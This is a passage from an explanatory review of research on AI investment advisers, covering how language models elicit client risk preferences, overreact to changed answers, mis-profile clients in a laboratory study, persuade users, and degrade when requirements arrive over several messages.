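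Clients may write to a chat assistant whenever the market frightens them, rather than wait for a scheduled consultation, and Capponi and colleagues expect bias to be worse when market events prompt the contact. In an earlier draft, they also conjecture that there is a best frequency for an adviser to process client data that it collects continuously. By that logic, a chat assistant could collect information all the time but revise its record of the client's risk tolerance only every few months. It should still record a job loss or a home purchase right away, because the argument for delay concerns biased reports of attitude.

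### Clients who want fewer stocks in a recession

Capponi and colleagues also consider whether an adviser should follow a client who really becomes more averse to risk in recessions. In their simulations of ten years of investing, clients who held 60% in stocks throughout earned an average total return of 88%, while those who cut the share to 42% in every recession earned 74%. Capponi and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging clients to keep a fixed mix.

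This result depends heavily on market assumptions drawn from historical averages. The simulation assumes that stocks have an expected return of 13.7% a year in recessions and 8.1% in periods of growth, and that they are only slightly more volatile in recessions. Under the portfolio rule, a client's risk aversion would therefore have to rise by more than two-thirds before the recommended stock share fell. If it doubled, the rule would recommend selling some stocks. The simulation also assumes that everyone knows immediately when a recession begins, which is rarely possible in practice.

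### Learning from repeated answers

Capponi and colleagues expect random errors in clients' answers to be another reason to ask less often. Wang and Wong (2026) conclude nearly the opposite in *PreFER*, because their adviser combines answers instead of replacing each one with the next.

The adviser recommends an investment and describes the possible gains and losses with their probabilities, rather than asking for a risk aversion figure, which few clients could give. The client scores the recommendation before knowing how it turns out, and says whether it is too cautious or too bold. The adviser then updates its estimate of the client's risk aversion and tries again until the score is high enough.

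Wang and Wong prove that even when the scores contain errors, the probability that the adviser eventually makes an acceptable recommendation approaches 100%. The proof covers a simplified market and one mathematical form of preferences, in which a client's dislike of a given dollar gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. It also treats the adviser's market outlook as given while the client is scoring.

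The adviser can thus reduce random error by asking more questions, as long as the client's attitude stays the same in the meantime. Bias is harder to remove this way. A frightened client would probably score every risky recommendation too low, and the adviser would end up with a precise estimate of how the client feels while frightened. A sensible compromise is to ask several questions at each consultation but leave some time between consultations.

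### When a question is worth its cost

An adviser can also ask the client when it has a particular reason to. In *Robo-advising*, Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019) designed an adviser that learns a client's risk aversion from the portfolios the client chooses in different markets. Their model penalizes each request for a choice, so the adviser sometimes invests using an old estimate instead of asking. They prove that its performance approaches that of an adviser that knows the client's risk aversion perfectly.

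The cost formula can be used to estimate roughly what a single question is worth. Suppose a client has $50,000 and a risk aversion of 2 so far, and a new answer suggests 4. The adviser assigns equal probability to the answer being a mistake and to the client having changed. The table shows the yearly cost of keeping the old portfolio, adopting the new one, or choosing the compromise with the lowest average cost.

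| Share in stocks | Cost if the answer was a mistake | Cost if the client has changed | Average cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 78% | $0 | $391 | $195 |
| 52% | $87 | $43 | $65 |
| 39% | $195 | $0 | $98 |

A question that settled whether the client had changed would save the $65 a year that the compromise still costs. The question is therefore worth asking if the client would value the time and annoyance of answering it at less than $65 for each year that the adviser would otherwise remain uncertain. Even if the adviser saw only a one-in-ten chance that the client had changed, the question would be worth $32 a year, which is well above the value of the time and annoyance involved in answering a short chat message.

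The question is worth this much only because the two explanations call for different portfolios. If the client needs $40,000 of the money for a home deposit in two years, that part belongs in cash whether or not the new answer was a mistake. A question about risk tolerance then affects only the other $10,000, so it is worth about $13 a year.

The adviser also needs a reply that distinguishes between the explanations. Asking the original question again may only repeat a misunderstanding, so the adviser should ask why the answer changed, as Bakshi and colleagues did in their scripted test. If the client says they misread the statements, the adviser can keep the old portfolio. If they say they have become more cautious, the adviser can move all the way to 39% instead of a third of the way.

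## A laboratory study of people advised by a model that profiles them once

An adviser can ask a useful clarifying question only if it notices that something is unclear. Takayanagi and colleagues tested how well the Llama-3.1 8B adviser got to know clients when it interviewed each of them only once. They recruited 64 people and analysed the results of 60, all students from Britain and Japan.

### One interview, then four companies

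Each participant played one of three invented investors instead of describing themselves. One investor was looking for growth, one for steady income and one for risk. Takayanagi and colleagues used role-play because free conversation with real clients varies too much for a fair comparison of advisers. Role-play also gave every interview a correct answer, which financial experts had helped to write.

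The income investor, for example, is Jason Matthews, a cautious 30-year-old who works in IT at an insurance company. His correct profile lists value stocks, regular dividends (payments companies make to shareholders) and defensive stocks (shares in companies that keep earning in a recession). The experts then ranked four companies by how many of these preferences each met. Coca-Cola met all three, Walmart two, JPMorgan Chase one and Amazon none.

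Takayanagi, Suzuki and colleagues describe the system behind the experiment in *FinPersona*. Its interview follows a list covering the client's preferred industries, growth or value stocks, dividends and sensitivity to the wider market. Risk tolerance and investment horizon could be added to the list.

The model in the experiment profiled each participant only once. It alone decided when the interview was over, and its profile stayed the same while the participant discussed the four companies one at a time. Participants then ranked the companies by how likely they were to buy each stock.

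A sample conversation on the poster by Takayanagi and colleagues shows a weakness of this arrangement. The investor is unsure about Amazon because online shopping seems sensitive to economic swings. The adviser replies that Amazon's cloud-computing business is less affected. The reply is informative, but the investor has just expressed a preference for steady companies, and Amazon is the experts' last choice for someone like Jason. A human adviser might have checked the profile after this remark, but the system had already finished collecting preferences, so the remark could not change the profile.

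### Nearly guesswork for the risk-taking investor

The researchers compared each profile with the experts' answers by hand to measure elicitation accuracy, the share of the investor's preferences that the profile got right. They also had human financial experts conduct the same interview.

| Investor played | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---:|---:|
| Growth | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Steady income | 0.82 | 0.89 |
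| Risk-taking | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The model matched the human expert for the growth investor and came close for the income investor. Almost all of its shortfall came from the risk-taking investor. If each preference is a choice between two options, such as growth or value, guessing would get half right, so 0.53 is barely better than guessing.

The human scores may rest on only a few conversations. They equal seven or eight correct answers out of nine, which three interviews about three preferences each could produce. If so, the gap for the growth and income investors is too small to mean much, but the gap for the risk-taking investor is harder to attribute to chance.

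It isn't clear why the risk-taking investor was so much harder to profile. A leaning toward caution in the model may have contributed, since *Investor risk profiles of large language models* found that Meta's Llama gives fairly cautious recommendations by default. A model that fills gaps with cautious assumptions would harm this investor most. But the participants also made mistakes, and the accuracy scores do not separate the two causes.

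### Confused participants and a model that did not ask

Some participants misunderstood the vocabulary. One asked for non-cyclical stocks, which are shares in companies that do about equally well in good times and bad, such as electricity suppliers and makers of basic groceries, but later in the interview expressed interest in the consumer discretionary sector. That sector is cyclical by definition. It sells things people can put off buying, such as cars and holidays, so its sales fall in a recession.

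The participant may have misunderstood "non-cyclical", or may have understood it but not known what "consumer discretionary" covers. Each explanation calls for a different profile. The adviser could have found out which was right by asking, in everyday words, whether the participant would accept a company whose sales drop in a recession. The conversation contained evidence of the problem, which a wrongly ticked box would not have provided, and a program could look for such contradictions before it finishes the profile.

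The interviewer did explain terms when participants asked, as in another sample exchange where a participant asks what dividends are. But someone who wrongly believes they know what "non-cyclical" means has no reason to ask.

Discussing a mistaken belief may not be enough to correct it, either. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked people how strongly they agreed with common misconceptions about investing, on a scale from −100 to 100. Participants then discussed a misconception with a chatbot or did an unrelated task. When the chatbot was told to correct the misconception, agreement fell by about 49 points more than after the unrelated task. When it was told only to discuss the misconception, it had no detectable effect on average, and 27.6% of participants became noticeably more convinced, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task.

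An adviser that only gathers preferences is closer to the chatbot that only discusses. The comparison is loose, because believing something false about investing is different from confusing two technical terms, but it suggests that developers should explicitly instruct an adviser to correct misunderstandings during the interview.

Takayanagi and colleagues also found errors by the model. In one example, a participant said they were young, wanted aggressive growth and were happy to take some risk. The model still recommended conservative companies that pay dividends, such as large utilities. It had inferred a cautious preference from the participant's earlier mention of liking "stable companies" or investing for the long term.

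This is premature lock-in within a single conversation. The model gave more weight to its guess from an early remark than to the client's later, explicit statement. The guess was also poor, because long-term investors can often take more risk.

In another example, a participant hesitated between growth and value stocks, and the model recorded a preference for growth without checking. Because the profile reduced the conversation to a few sentences, an adviser reading it could not tell this preference from one the participant had stated firmly. Recording "undecided" would have given the adviser a reason to ask again.

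### Worse than having no profile

To measure the effect on decisions, Takayanagi and colleagues compared each participant's ranking of the four companies with the experts' ranking. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if somebody ranks at random. For four companies, it equals:

1 − D/10

D is the sum of the squared differences between the four companies' positions in the two rankings. If someone playing Jason puts Amazon first and leaves the other three in the experts' order, Amazon is three places out and each of the others is one place out, so D is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. This one misjudgement lowers the correlation to −0.2, which is worse than a random ranking would score on average.

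| Adviser | Average agreement with experts |
|---|---:|
| Had no profile | 0.110 |
| Had a profile, all participants | 0.310 |
| Had a profile, elicitation succeeded | 0.481 |
| Had a profile, elicitation failed | −0.228 |

The researchers counted elicitation as successful if the accuracy was at least 0.5. For an investor with three preferences, that means getting two or three right. Participants agreed with the experts much more after successful elicitation than when the adviser had no profile. After failed elicitation, they did worse on average than if they had ranked the companies at random.

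Profiling still helped overall, raising average agreement from 0.110 to 0.310. If the last two rows of the table together cover everyone in the row above them, the averages imply that elicitation succeeded for about three-quarters of participants. The gain for this majority outweighed the harm to participants with wrong profiles.

The difference between 0.481 and −0.228 probably overstates the harm that a wrong profile does by itself, because the researchers could not randomly choose whose elicitation would fail. A participant who confuses growth with value will tend to get a bad profile and might also rank the companies badly without an adviser. Failures were also more common for the risk-taking investor, whose companies may have been harder to rank. A cleaner test would randomly give some participants a wrong profile and see whether they noticed.

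The study also had few participants. One group compared an adviser that had a profile with one that did not, and another compared two advisers with different personalities. If the groups were equal, each had 30 people, and the result for failed elicitation comes from only about seven. The direction of the effect is plausible, since an adviser with a wrong profile argues for the wrong companies, but its size is very uncertain.

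### Participants rated good and bad advisers about equally

A wrong profile would matter less if clients noticed and corrected it. After the conversations, participants rated their adviser on seven-point scales for trust, usefulness, satisfaction and other qualities. The advisers with and without a profile got similar ratings. The adviser with a profile was rated significantly better only for providing financial knowledge.

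One statement participants rated was that the adviser understood their needs. Having a profile improved their decisions but made no significant difference even to this rating. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, which Takayanagi and colleagues describe in the *FinPersona* paper, personalised advice similarly led to more accurate decisions but not necessarily to more satisfied users.

The comparison of personalities is more worrying. Both advisers had a profile, but the researchers instructed one to be extroverted and the other conscientious. Participants agreed with the experts more after talking to the conscientious adviser (0.260) than the extroverted one (0.122). Yet they rated their intention to use the extroverted adviser about 12% higher and their satisfaction with it about 6% higher.

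To correct a profile, a client has to notice that the advice doesn't fit, and then realise that the adviser has misunderstood them rather than conclude that an expert knows better. The ratings suggest that many people would not notice the poor fit. A profile that says "non-cyclical" will also look right to a client who used that word by mistake.

The ratings are only indirect evidence, since a participant could spot a specific error and still rate a friendly adviser highly. People may also pay closer attention when the money and goals are their own. But these participants had a written description of the investor they were playing, whereas many real clients have never put their goals into words.

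*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) also suggests that people judge advice partly by how it sounds. In the study, 285 American adults read advice on eight financial decisions. The researchers varied the writing style and the stated source but kept the recommendation the same. Style had the strongest influence on how people judged the message and its safety, and they liked expert-style advice best even when no source was given. A language model can write in that style even when its profile of the client is wrong.

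### How far people follow AI advice

Two larger experiments from 2026 measured what people do with AI advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5 mini. Participants chose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For the amount each person was investing, one fund would leave them with more money whatever the market did, but it was hard to work out which.

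When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. When they told it to promote the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by 29.3 points. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants knew it represented a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Human amateurs paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

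An adviser with an outdated profile hasn't been instructed to mislead, so this experiment measures a different failure. But it shows that people often fail to notice bad advice from a newer model, even when the correct answer doesn't depend on their preferences. Advice that is wrong only for them may be harder or easier to notice, depending on how well they know what they want.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions and carried the investment risk themselves. Each divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. The researchers then showed each person one of two AI recommendations, aggressive or conservative, which they assigned at random and did not tailor to anyone. Participants could then revise their choice.

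About 81% of the employees revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference to this share.

Clients only partly follow the advice, so their own judgement limits the damage from a bad profile. In the earlier example of a client with $50,000 who needs a home deposit in two years, the outdated plan put 70% in stocks and the sensible one put 14%. If 37% of that 56-point gap reached the client's portfolio, the client would hold about 21 percentage points too much in stocks, or roughly $10,000. The same caution would limit the benefit of good advice after the adviser corrected its profile.

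### Invented investors with fixed preferences

The investors' preferences never changed in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment, which is its biggest limitation for studying lock-in. Jason, for example, wanted regular dividends throughout. The experiment can show that a model misunderstood someone and kept using the mistaken profile, but not whether it would update a correct profile after the client lost a job or decided to buy a home.

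The preferences the researchers scored were also mostly about kinds of companies. A model that is poor at choosing between Coca-Cola and Amazon for a client may be better at deciding how much the client should hold in stocks. The participants were students, many of whom probably had little experience of investing, and older clients might have confused fewer terms.

Llama-3.1 8B was a small model when Meta released it in 2024, and current models are far more capable. They would probably make fewer obvious errors, such as recommending utilities to someone who has just asked for aggressive growth. But even a well-written profile will go out of date if nobody updates it, and newer models still sometimes end the interview too early in simulated conversations.

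Researchers could run larger tests by having language models play the clients, but simulated clients may not behave like real ones. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?*, followed 80 people who traded with pretend money and asked models to predict what each would do the next day. When predicting whether a person would trade, no model reliably beat a simple rule based on that person's recent activity. The models did even worse at predicting what people would buy or sell.

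*Conv-FinRe* (2026), a test of financial recommendations, combines real people's survey answers and investment choices with generated conversations between client and adviser. Its clients therefore have realistic preferences, but the conversations have to stay consistent with each client's survey answers, so they are unlikely to reproduce the confusion and contradictions that misled Llama.

*My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a field experiment with customers of a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from AI alone with advice that a human banker and an AI had produced together. The AI was a specialised system for a series of yes-or-no investment decisions, so it did not interview customers or build a profile of their goals.

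A larger comparison is under way at HEC Montréal, a Canadian business school. In *Leveraging Technology to Enhance Access to Financial Advice*, d'Astous and Voigt (2026) plan to give about 2,000 consumers either no advice or advice from a financial planner, a planner with access to AI, or AI alone. The consumers will divide money among six assets over ten periods, which should show how each kind of advice affects their decisions as prices change. But the planners advise hypothetical clients with assigned ages and risk preferences, and the registered plan has no stage in which clients correct an earlier answer.

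## Audits that change one answer and compare the advice

A language model carries no information from one conversation to the next unless its developer has added a memory feature, so a researcher can describe the same client twice, change one detail the second time, and compare the two portfolios. Any difference comes either from that detail or from randomness in how the model generates its replies. The researcher can measure that randomness by repeating an identical description. A human adviser would remember the first description and might try to be consistent with it.

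An auditor can run this kind of audit without knowing the right portfolio. Experts who disagree about how much a 46-year-old should hold in stocks can still agree that the amount shouldn't depend on which day the client filled in the form.

### Which facts about a client count

Ross and Lo used a broader version of the method to find out which facts affect the advice most. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, dependants, risk tolerance, investment timeline and several other characteristics. They made these characteristics almost unrelated to one another, because if older clients were also richer, it would be hard to tell whether a model was responding to age or wealth. As a result, some of the clients are probably odd, such as 75-year-olds who plan to invest for more than 30 years.

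Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of the newer GPT-5.4) divided each client's money among 20 products, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo then fitted simple statistical models that predicted, for example, the share in stocks from the facts about the client. They tried two methods and kept whichever predicted better:

- A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts clients into groups by one fact at a time. A fact gets more weight if sorting by it leaves each group with more similar portfolios.
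- A form of linear regression gives each fact a coefficient, and a larger coefficient means more weight.

In both cases they scaled the weights to add up to 1. To measure how far a few facts dominate, they borrowed a formula that economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Each s is one fact's share of the weight, and k is the number of facts. The concentration would be 0.1 if ten facts had equal weight, and 1 if a single fact had all of it. For GPT-4o's stock allocations, risk tolerance had a share of 0.882, which contributed 0.778 (its square) to the total concentration of 0.780. All the other facts together contributed 0.002. The fitted model explained 88% of the variation in these allocations, so it is a fair description of how GPT-4o chose them.

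In their summary, Ross and Lo put the weight on risk tolerance at 57–88% in most of the models. Their detailed results for stocks, shown in the table, extend slightly lower.

| Model | Weight on risk tolerance | With compulsory web search |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% |

The full-size GPT-5.4 spread the remaining weight more evenly and took more account of age and timeline. But the timeline was not the most influential fact for any type of investment in any of the four models, even for cash, where it ought to matter a great deal. GPT-4o based its cash allocations mainly on risk tolerance (82%), while GPT-5.4 relied most on the client's easily accessible assets (30%).

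One goal did have a strong influence: whether the client was saving for education carried 45–84% of the weight for tax-advantaged accounts. The menu included an account designed for college savings but no product designed for buying a home. The models may act on a goal more readily when a product matches it by name, which would be little help to a client who needs a house deposit in two years.

Web search helped unevenly. The models almost never searched when they had the choice, so Ross and Lo required them to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions. In GPT-4o, this halved the weight of risk tolerance in cash allocations, to 42%. It made much less difference to stock allocations, and in GPT-5.4 Mini the weight of risk tolerance rose. (Ross and Lo write that the concentration for GPT-4o's stock allocations rose by 16%, but the weights in their appendix imply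 that it fell by a similar amount.) Searching also made the three GPT-5.4 models recommend more similar portfolios to different clients, which is unsurprising because current interest rates are the same for everyone.

It is debatable whether such heavy reliance on stated risk tolerance is a fault. Under the portfolio rule of Merton and Samuelson, a client's risk aversion is the only personal fact that matters if the client has no earnings and no date by which they need the money. Ross and Lo report that Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2025), found the same pattern in 32 models and considered it broadly appropriate. Ross and Lo object that investors overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses, so advice that closely follows a client's answer can still be unsuitable.

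For a client buying a home, Ross and Lo have the better argument, because the client needs the deposit just as much however willing they are to take risks. Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich had found the same weakness in GPT-4 soon after its release. In *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, they reported that its portfolios reflected risk tolerance but were "rather insensitive to the investment horizon".

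### Real households and their two answers

Ross and Lo's weights show the relative importance of each fact, but not how many percentage points the recommended stock share changes when one answer changes. Bakshi and colleagues measured this directly, using 800 real households from the US panel. Each household had at least $5,000 in financial assets and had answered the same risk question in 2007 and 2009.

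The researchers described each household as it was in 2007, once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer. One example is a 46-year-old with a high school diploma, an income of $43,000, a net worth of $219,000 and $37,000 in financial assets, who would take average risks for average returns. Seven models from five companies each replied with only the percentage to hold in stocks. The swing is the average difference, in percentage points, between the recommendations for a household's two answers.

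| Model | Swing, all households | Swing if the answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

Nearly all of the average change in recommended stock share comes from the roughly 42% of audited households that changed their answer. Gemini's recommendations for those households moved by an average of 35.1 points, and 42% of that is 14.7 points, close to its overall average of 14.9. The other households' two prompts were identical, so only randomness could make their recommendations differ. Depending on the model, the recommended stock share moved by 20 points or more for between 23% and 35% of all households.

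The result is unlikely to be an artifact of the set-up. Bakshi and colleagues reworded the prompt in three ways for 100 of the households. They told the model it had a legal duty to act in the client's best interest, let the client speak in the first person, or asked for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. No rewording changed any model's swing by more than 2.5 points. Lowering the setting that controls randomness made no detectable difference either. The two sets of ratings from Basel and Berlin, with no crisis between them, produced swings of 11 to 18 points.

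The short profiles probably increase the influence of the risk answer, because they give the models only five other facts and leave out debts, goals and timeline. But Ross and Lo's client descriptions were much fuller, and risk tolerance still accounted for more than half of the weight for stocks.

In another test, Bakshi and colleagues described each of 100 households from a 2022 survey to the models eleven times, once for each rating from 0 to 10 of the household's willingness to take risks. The models recommended 48 to 72 percentage points more in stocks at a rating of 10 than at 0. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth.

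Real investors differ far less. Based on what American households held in 2022, these 100 would have between 26% and 37% in stocks across the whole range of ratings. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak standard for good advice, because many people rarely adjust their investments. But it suggests that a client who followed the models closely would trade much more after changing an answer than people normally do.

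### How much movement the answer could justify

The advice should change somewhat when an answer changes, because the new answer contains some information about the client's attitude. The formula for interpreting noisy answers implies that a one-step change in the answer to the US question should move the estimate of the client's attitude by about a third of a step. To convert this into a change in the recommended percentage of stocks, Bakshi and colleagues also needed to know how far each model would move its advice if the client's attitude really had changed by a full step.

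They estimated this by telling the models, in a line added to the prompt for 200 households, that answers to the risk question were very reliable. They then calculated how much the advice would have moved if each model had responded this way to the estimated attitude instead of the raw answer. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this benchmark was 4.6 points. Without the added line, its advice for the same households moved 11.2 points, 2.4 times as much. Mistral Large 4 had the highest ratio, at 3.3.

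The added line made little difference. Without it, five of the models responded to the answer 96–100% as strongly as they did with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77%, while the formula would allow 33%. So by default, most of the models treated a single answer as almost perfectly reliable.

The ratios of 2.4 to 3.3 depend on the formula's assumptions that errors are unrelated to the client's attitude and circumstances, that the retest correlation measures reliability, and that each step in the answer moves the advice equally far. They also hold only if a model that is told the answer is very reliable responds to it as it would to the client's true attitude.

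This last assumption is the hardest to check. The ratios are too low if a model took the added line as a request to rely on the answer more than it otherwise would, and too high if it ignored the line and continued to make some allowance for error. The models respond to a line with the opposite message, so they don't ignore all such lines, but this doesn't show how they interpret them.

The ratios also shrink if the answer is more reliable than the two-year correlation suggests, for instance because some households really changed their minds during the crisis.

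| Assumed reliability | Actual swing as a multiple of the benchmark |
|---:|---:|
| 0.47 | 2.4–3.3 |
| 0.57 | 1.8–2.4 |
| 0.68 | 1.4–1.8 |
| 0.80 | 1.1–1.5 |

At the optimistic figure of 0.80, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is statistically indistinguishable from the benchmark, but the other six models still move too far. Most of these models therefore seem likely to overreact, though by an uncertain amount. The swings themselves don't depend on any of these assumptions.

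### Larger swings for younger clients

Averaged over the seven models, the swing was 20.4 points for households under 40, 13.6 for those aged 40 to 59, and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. The panel shows that younger people change their answers more often, and the models also react more strongly when they do. In the test with ratings from 0 to 10, each extra point added 8.4 percentage points to the recommended stock share for clients under 40 and 5.2 for those aged 60 and over. The models limit how much stock they recommend to older clients, however high their rating. At a rating of 10, they recommended 85% in stocks to the younger group and 55% to the older one.

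This stronger reaction may be partly correct. Under the portfolio rule, secure future earnings count as extra wealth, so the same change in risk aversion should alter the allocation of a young worker's savings more than a pensioner's. But for the same reason, a mistaken answer costs the young worker more, and the young worker's answers are also less stable than the pensioner's.

Swings were also larger for poorer households, at 17.1 points for the poorest third and 11.2 for the richest third. But poorer households were younger, and Bakshi and colleagues detected no remaining effect of wealth after controlling for age, income and education.

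### Human advisers react less to the client

Models seem to react to declared risk tolerance much more than people do. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Rumpf, Haliassos, Kosyakova and Otter, *From Humans to Algorithms*, in which one model's advice responded about three times as strongly as professional and amateur human advisers' advice did.

In an earlier experiment, the same four economists recruited 424 independent financial advisers and 450 members of the public in Germany (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024, *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*). Each participant advised five invented clients, described by 14 facts, on how much of their retirement savings to put in risky assets. Both groups recommended less risk for clients who were older or more risk-averse, and more for those with higher incomes or more wealth. The advisers adjusted more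 than the public did for age and risk tolerance.

The participants also ticked the facts they considered relevant. Among the professionals, 75% ticked age, 71% income and 69% risk tolerance. The advisers believed they were considering several facts at once, though ticking a fact doesn't mean they gave it weight.

Human advice may depend more on the adviser than on the client. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) studied the portfolios of Canadian households that had financial advisers. The adviser's identity explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than the client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and other characteristics did. Rumpf and colleagues put the difference at one and a half times. In an earlier draft, Foerster and colleagues (2014) wrote that advisers steered clients into similar portfolios whatever the clients'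 risk preferences or stage of life.

A client of such an adviser is fairly safe if they tick the wrong box, but a client whose attitude has really shifted may see little change in their portfolio. The comparison with the models is loose, because the Canadian study measured portfolios shaped by years of advice and the clients' own inertia, while the audits recorded immediate recommendations that no client received. Human advice is still a poor standard for correcting AI's overreaction, because it stays steady partly by taking little account of the client.

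Not every comparison finds the models more responsive. In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) gave the same ten invented clients to 190 private-banking advisers and to versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Each chose one of seven portfolios per client, numbered from safest to riskiest. The advisers' choices averaged 3.68, and the models chose safer portfolios. When the prompt contained no details about a human adviser, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 steps lower than the advisers' and Gemini's was 1.15 steps lower. The models' choices also covered a narrower range. When the advisers chose a portfolio one step riskier for one client than for another, the models' choices typically rose by less than a step.

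A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that a model was three times as sensitive. The advisers had to infer the ten clients' attitudes to investing from descriptions of their age, wealth, income, experience and lifestyle. A model could well respond strongly when it is told a client's risk tolerance but weakly when it has to infer it. The choice of models may also matter. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* cautions that the results apply mainly to wealthy investors.

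A smaller Swiss study by Hens and Nordlie is consistent with this explanation. The University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025) reports that bankers and two early chatbots rated the risk profiles of ten clients on a scale of 1 to 5. The bankers' and chatbots' ratings did not differ significantly for about half of the clients, and the bankers disagreed among themselves more than the chatbots varied. But the chatbots relied on general rules and missed details specific to each client.

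### Where lock-in could come from

Changing the client's answer about risk moved the models' advice many times as far as repeating the same prompt did, which suggests that the models don't ignore new answers. In a later test by Bakshi and colleagues, the prompt displayed the client's previous answer next to the new one, and the models still followed the new one. So when an adviser keeps recommending a portfolio that no longer suits the client, it is unlikely to be because the model can't respond to a new risk answer.

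A more likely explanation is that the new answer never reaches the model. An adviser that asks once and saves the reply in a client profile will give the model that reply every time, and the model will follow it as closely as a new one. An outdated profile does more harm because the models respond strongly to the risk answer. Each step in the answer to the US question moved the recommended stock share by 20 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. If a client's attitude has shifted by one step since the interview, the adviser could put $10,000 to $14,000 too much or too little of a $50,000 portfolio into stocks.

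Other facts about the client could expose the problem, but the models may give them too little weight. If a client listed as "comfortable with risk" mentions buying a home in two years, that is a good reason to move most of the money out of stocks. But in Ross and Lo's results, the timeline mattered far less than the risk answer in most models. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, which compares leading models across 21 countries, similarly reports that the models failed to account for a household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it.

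This part of the argument is less secure, because a low average weight across 1,000 clients doesn't prove that a model would neglect one client's firm purchase date. GPT-5.4 also already distributed its weight better than GPT-4o. A more direct test would reverse the audit by Bakshi and colleagues, keeping the risk answer fixed and changing only the date when the client needs the money. It would be cheap, since that audit and its checks cost about $98 in fees.

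Both audits also gave the models all the information in one message. In a real conversation, the old answer, the new answer and the plan to buy a home may be many messages apart, with no label showing which is current. The Llama adviser in the laboratory study kept relying on a guess based on an early remark even after the participant had asked for aggressive growth. A model that follows a new answer in a fresh prompt could make the same mistake in a long conversation.

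## Simulated conversations in which requirements arrive late or change

Nearly all research on how models handle facts that arrive over several messages uses tasks outside finance, such as programming, where researchers can check the final answer.

### The same request in one message or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 tasks from existing tests into pieces. In one task, the model must work out how long a boy called Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add his speed, the target and the melting, with at most one piece in each message.

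A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each format, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

Average performance fell from about 90% when the whole request came at once to 65% when it came in pieces, and every model did worse on every kind of task. Laban and Hayashi also report a 39% loss, which is the average of the proportional losses, so a fall from 30 to 15 counts as much as one from 90 to 45. The table shows the scores, out of 100, for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested.

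| Task | Whole request at once | Request in pieces |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 |
| Writing commands for other software | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| School maths problems | 91.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table in a sentence | 54.6 | 28.6 |
| Summarising about 20 documents | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The rewording explains little of the drop. When the models got all the pieces of a request as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance. Splitting a request into even two messages caused trouble for both models tested that way. Models that reason at length before replying did no better than the others.

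Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models could often still do the task, but whether they succeeded on a given attempt depended largely on chance. Laban and Hayashi compared each model's better attempts at a task (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its worse ones (the 10th percentile). When the request came in pieces, the better attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between better and worse attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points.

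Two clients who give an adviser the same facts might therefore get quite different advice. A portfolio is harder to mark right or wrong than a maths answer, but a developer could still run this kind of test by repeating a conversation several times. The developer could then measure how much the recommended stock share varies, and how far it is from the share the model recommends when it gets all the facts at once.

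### How an early answer affects later ones

In the snowball problem, a model can go wrong by answering as soon as it knows Jay's speed and target. At 20 snowballs an hour, Jay would make 60 in three hours if none melted. The user then mentions that eight melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

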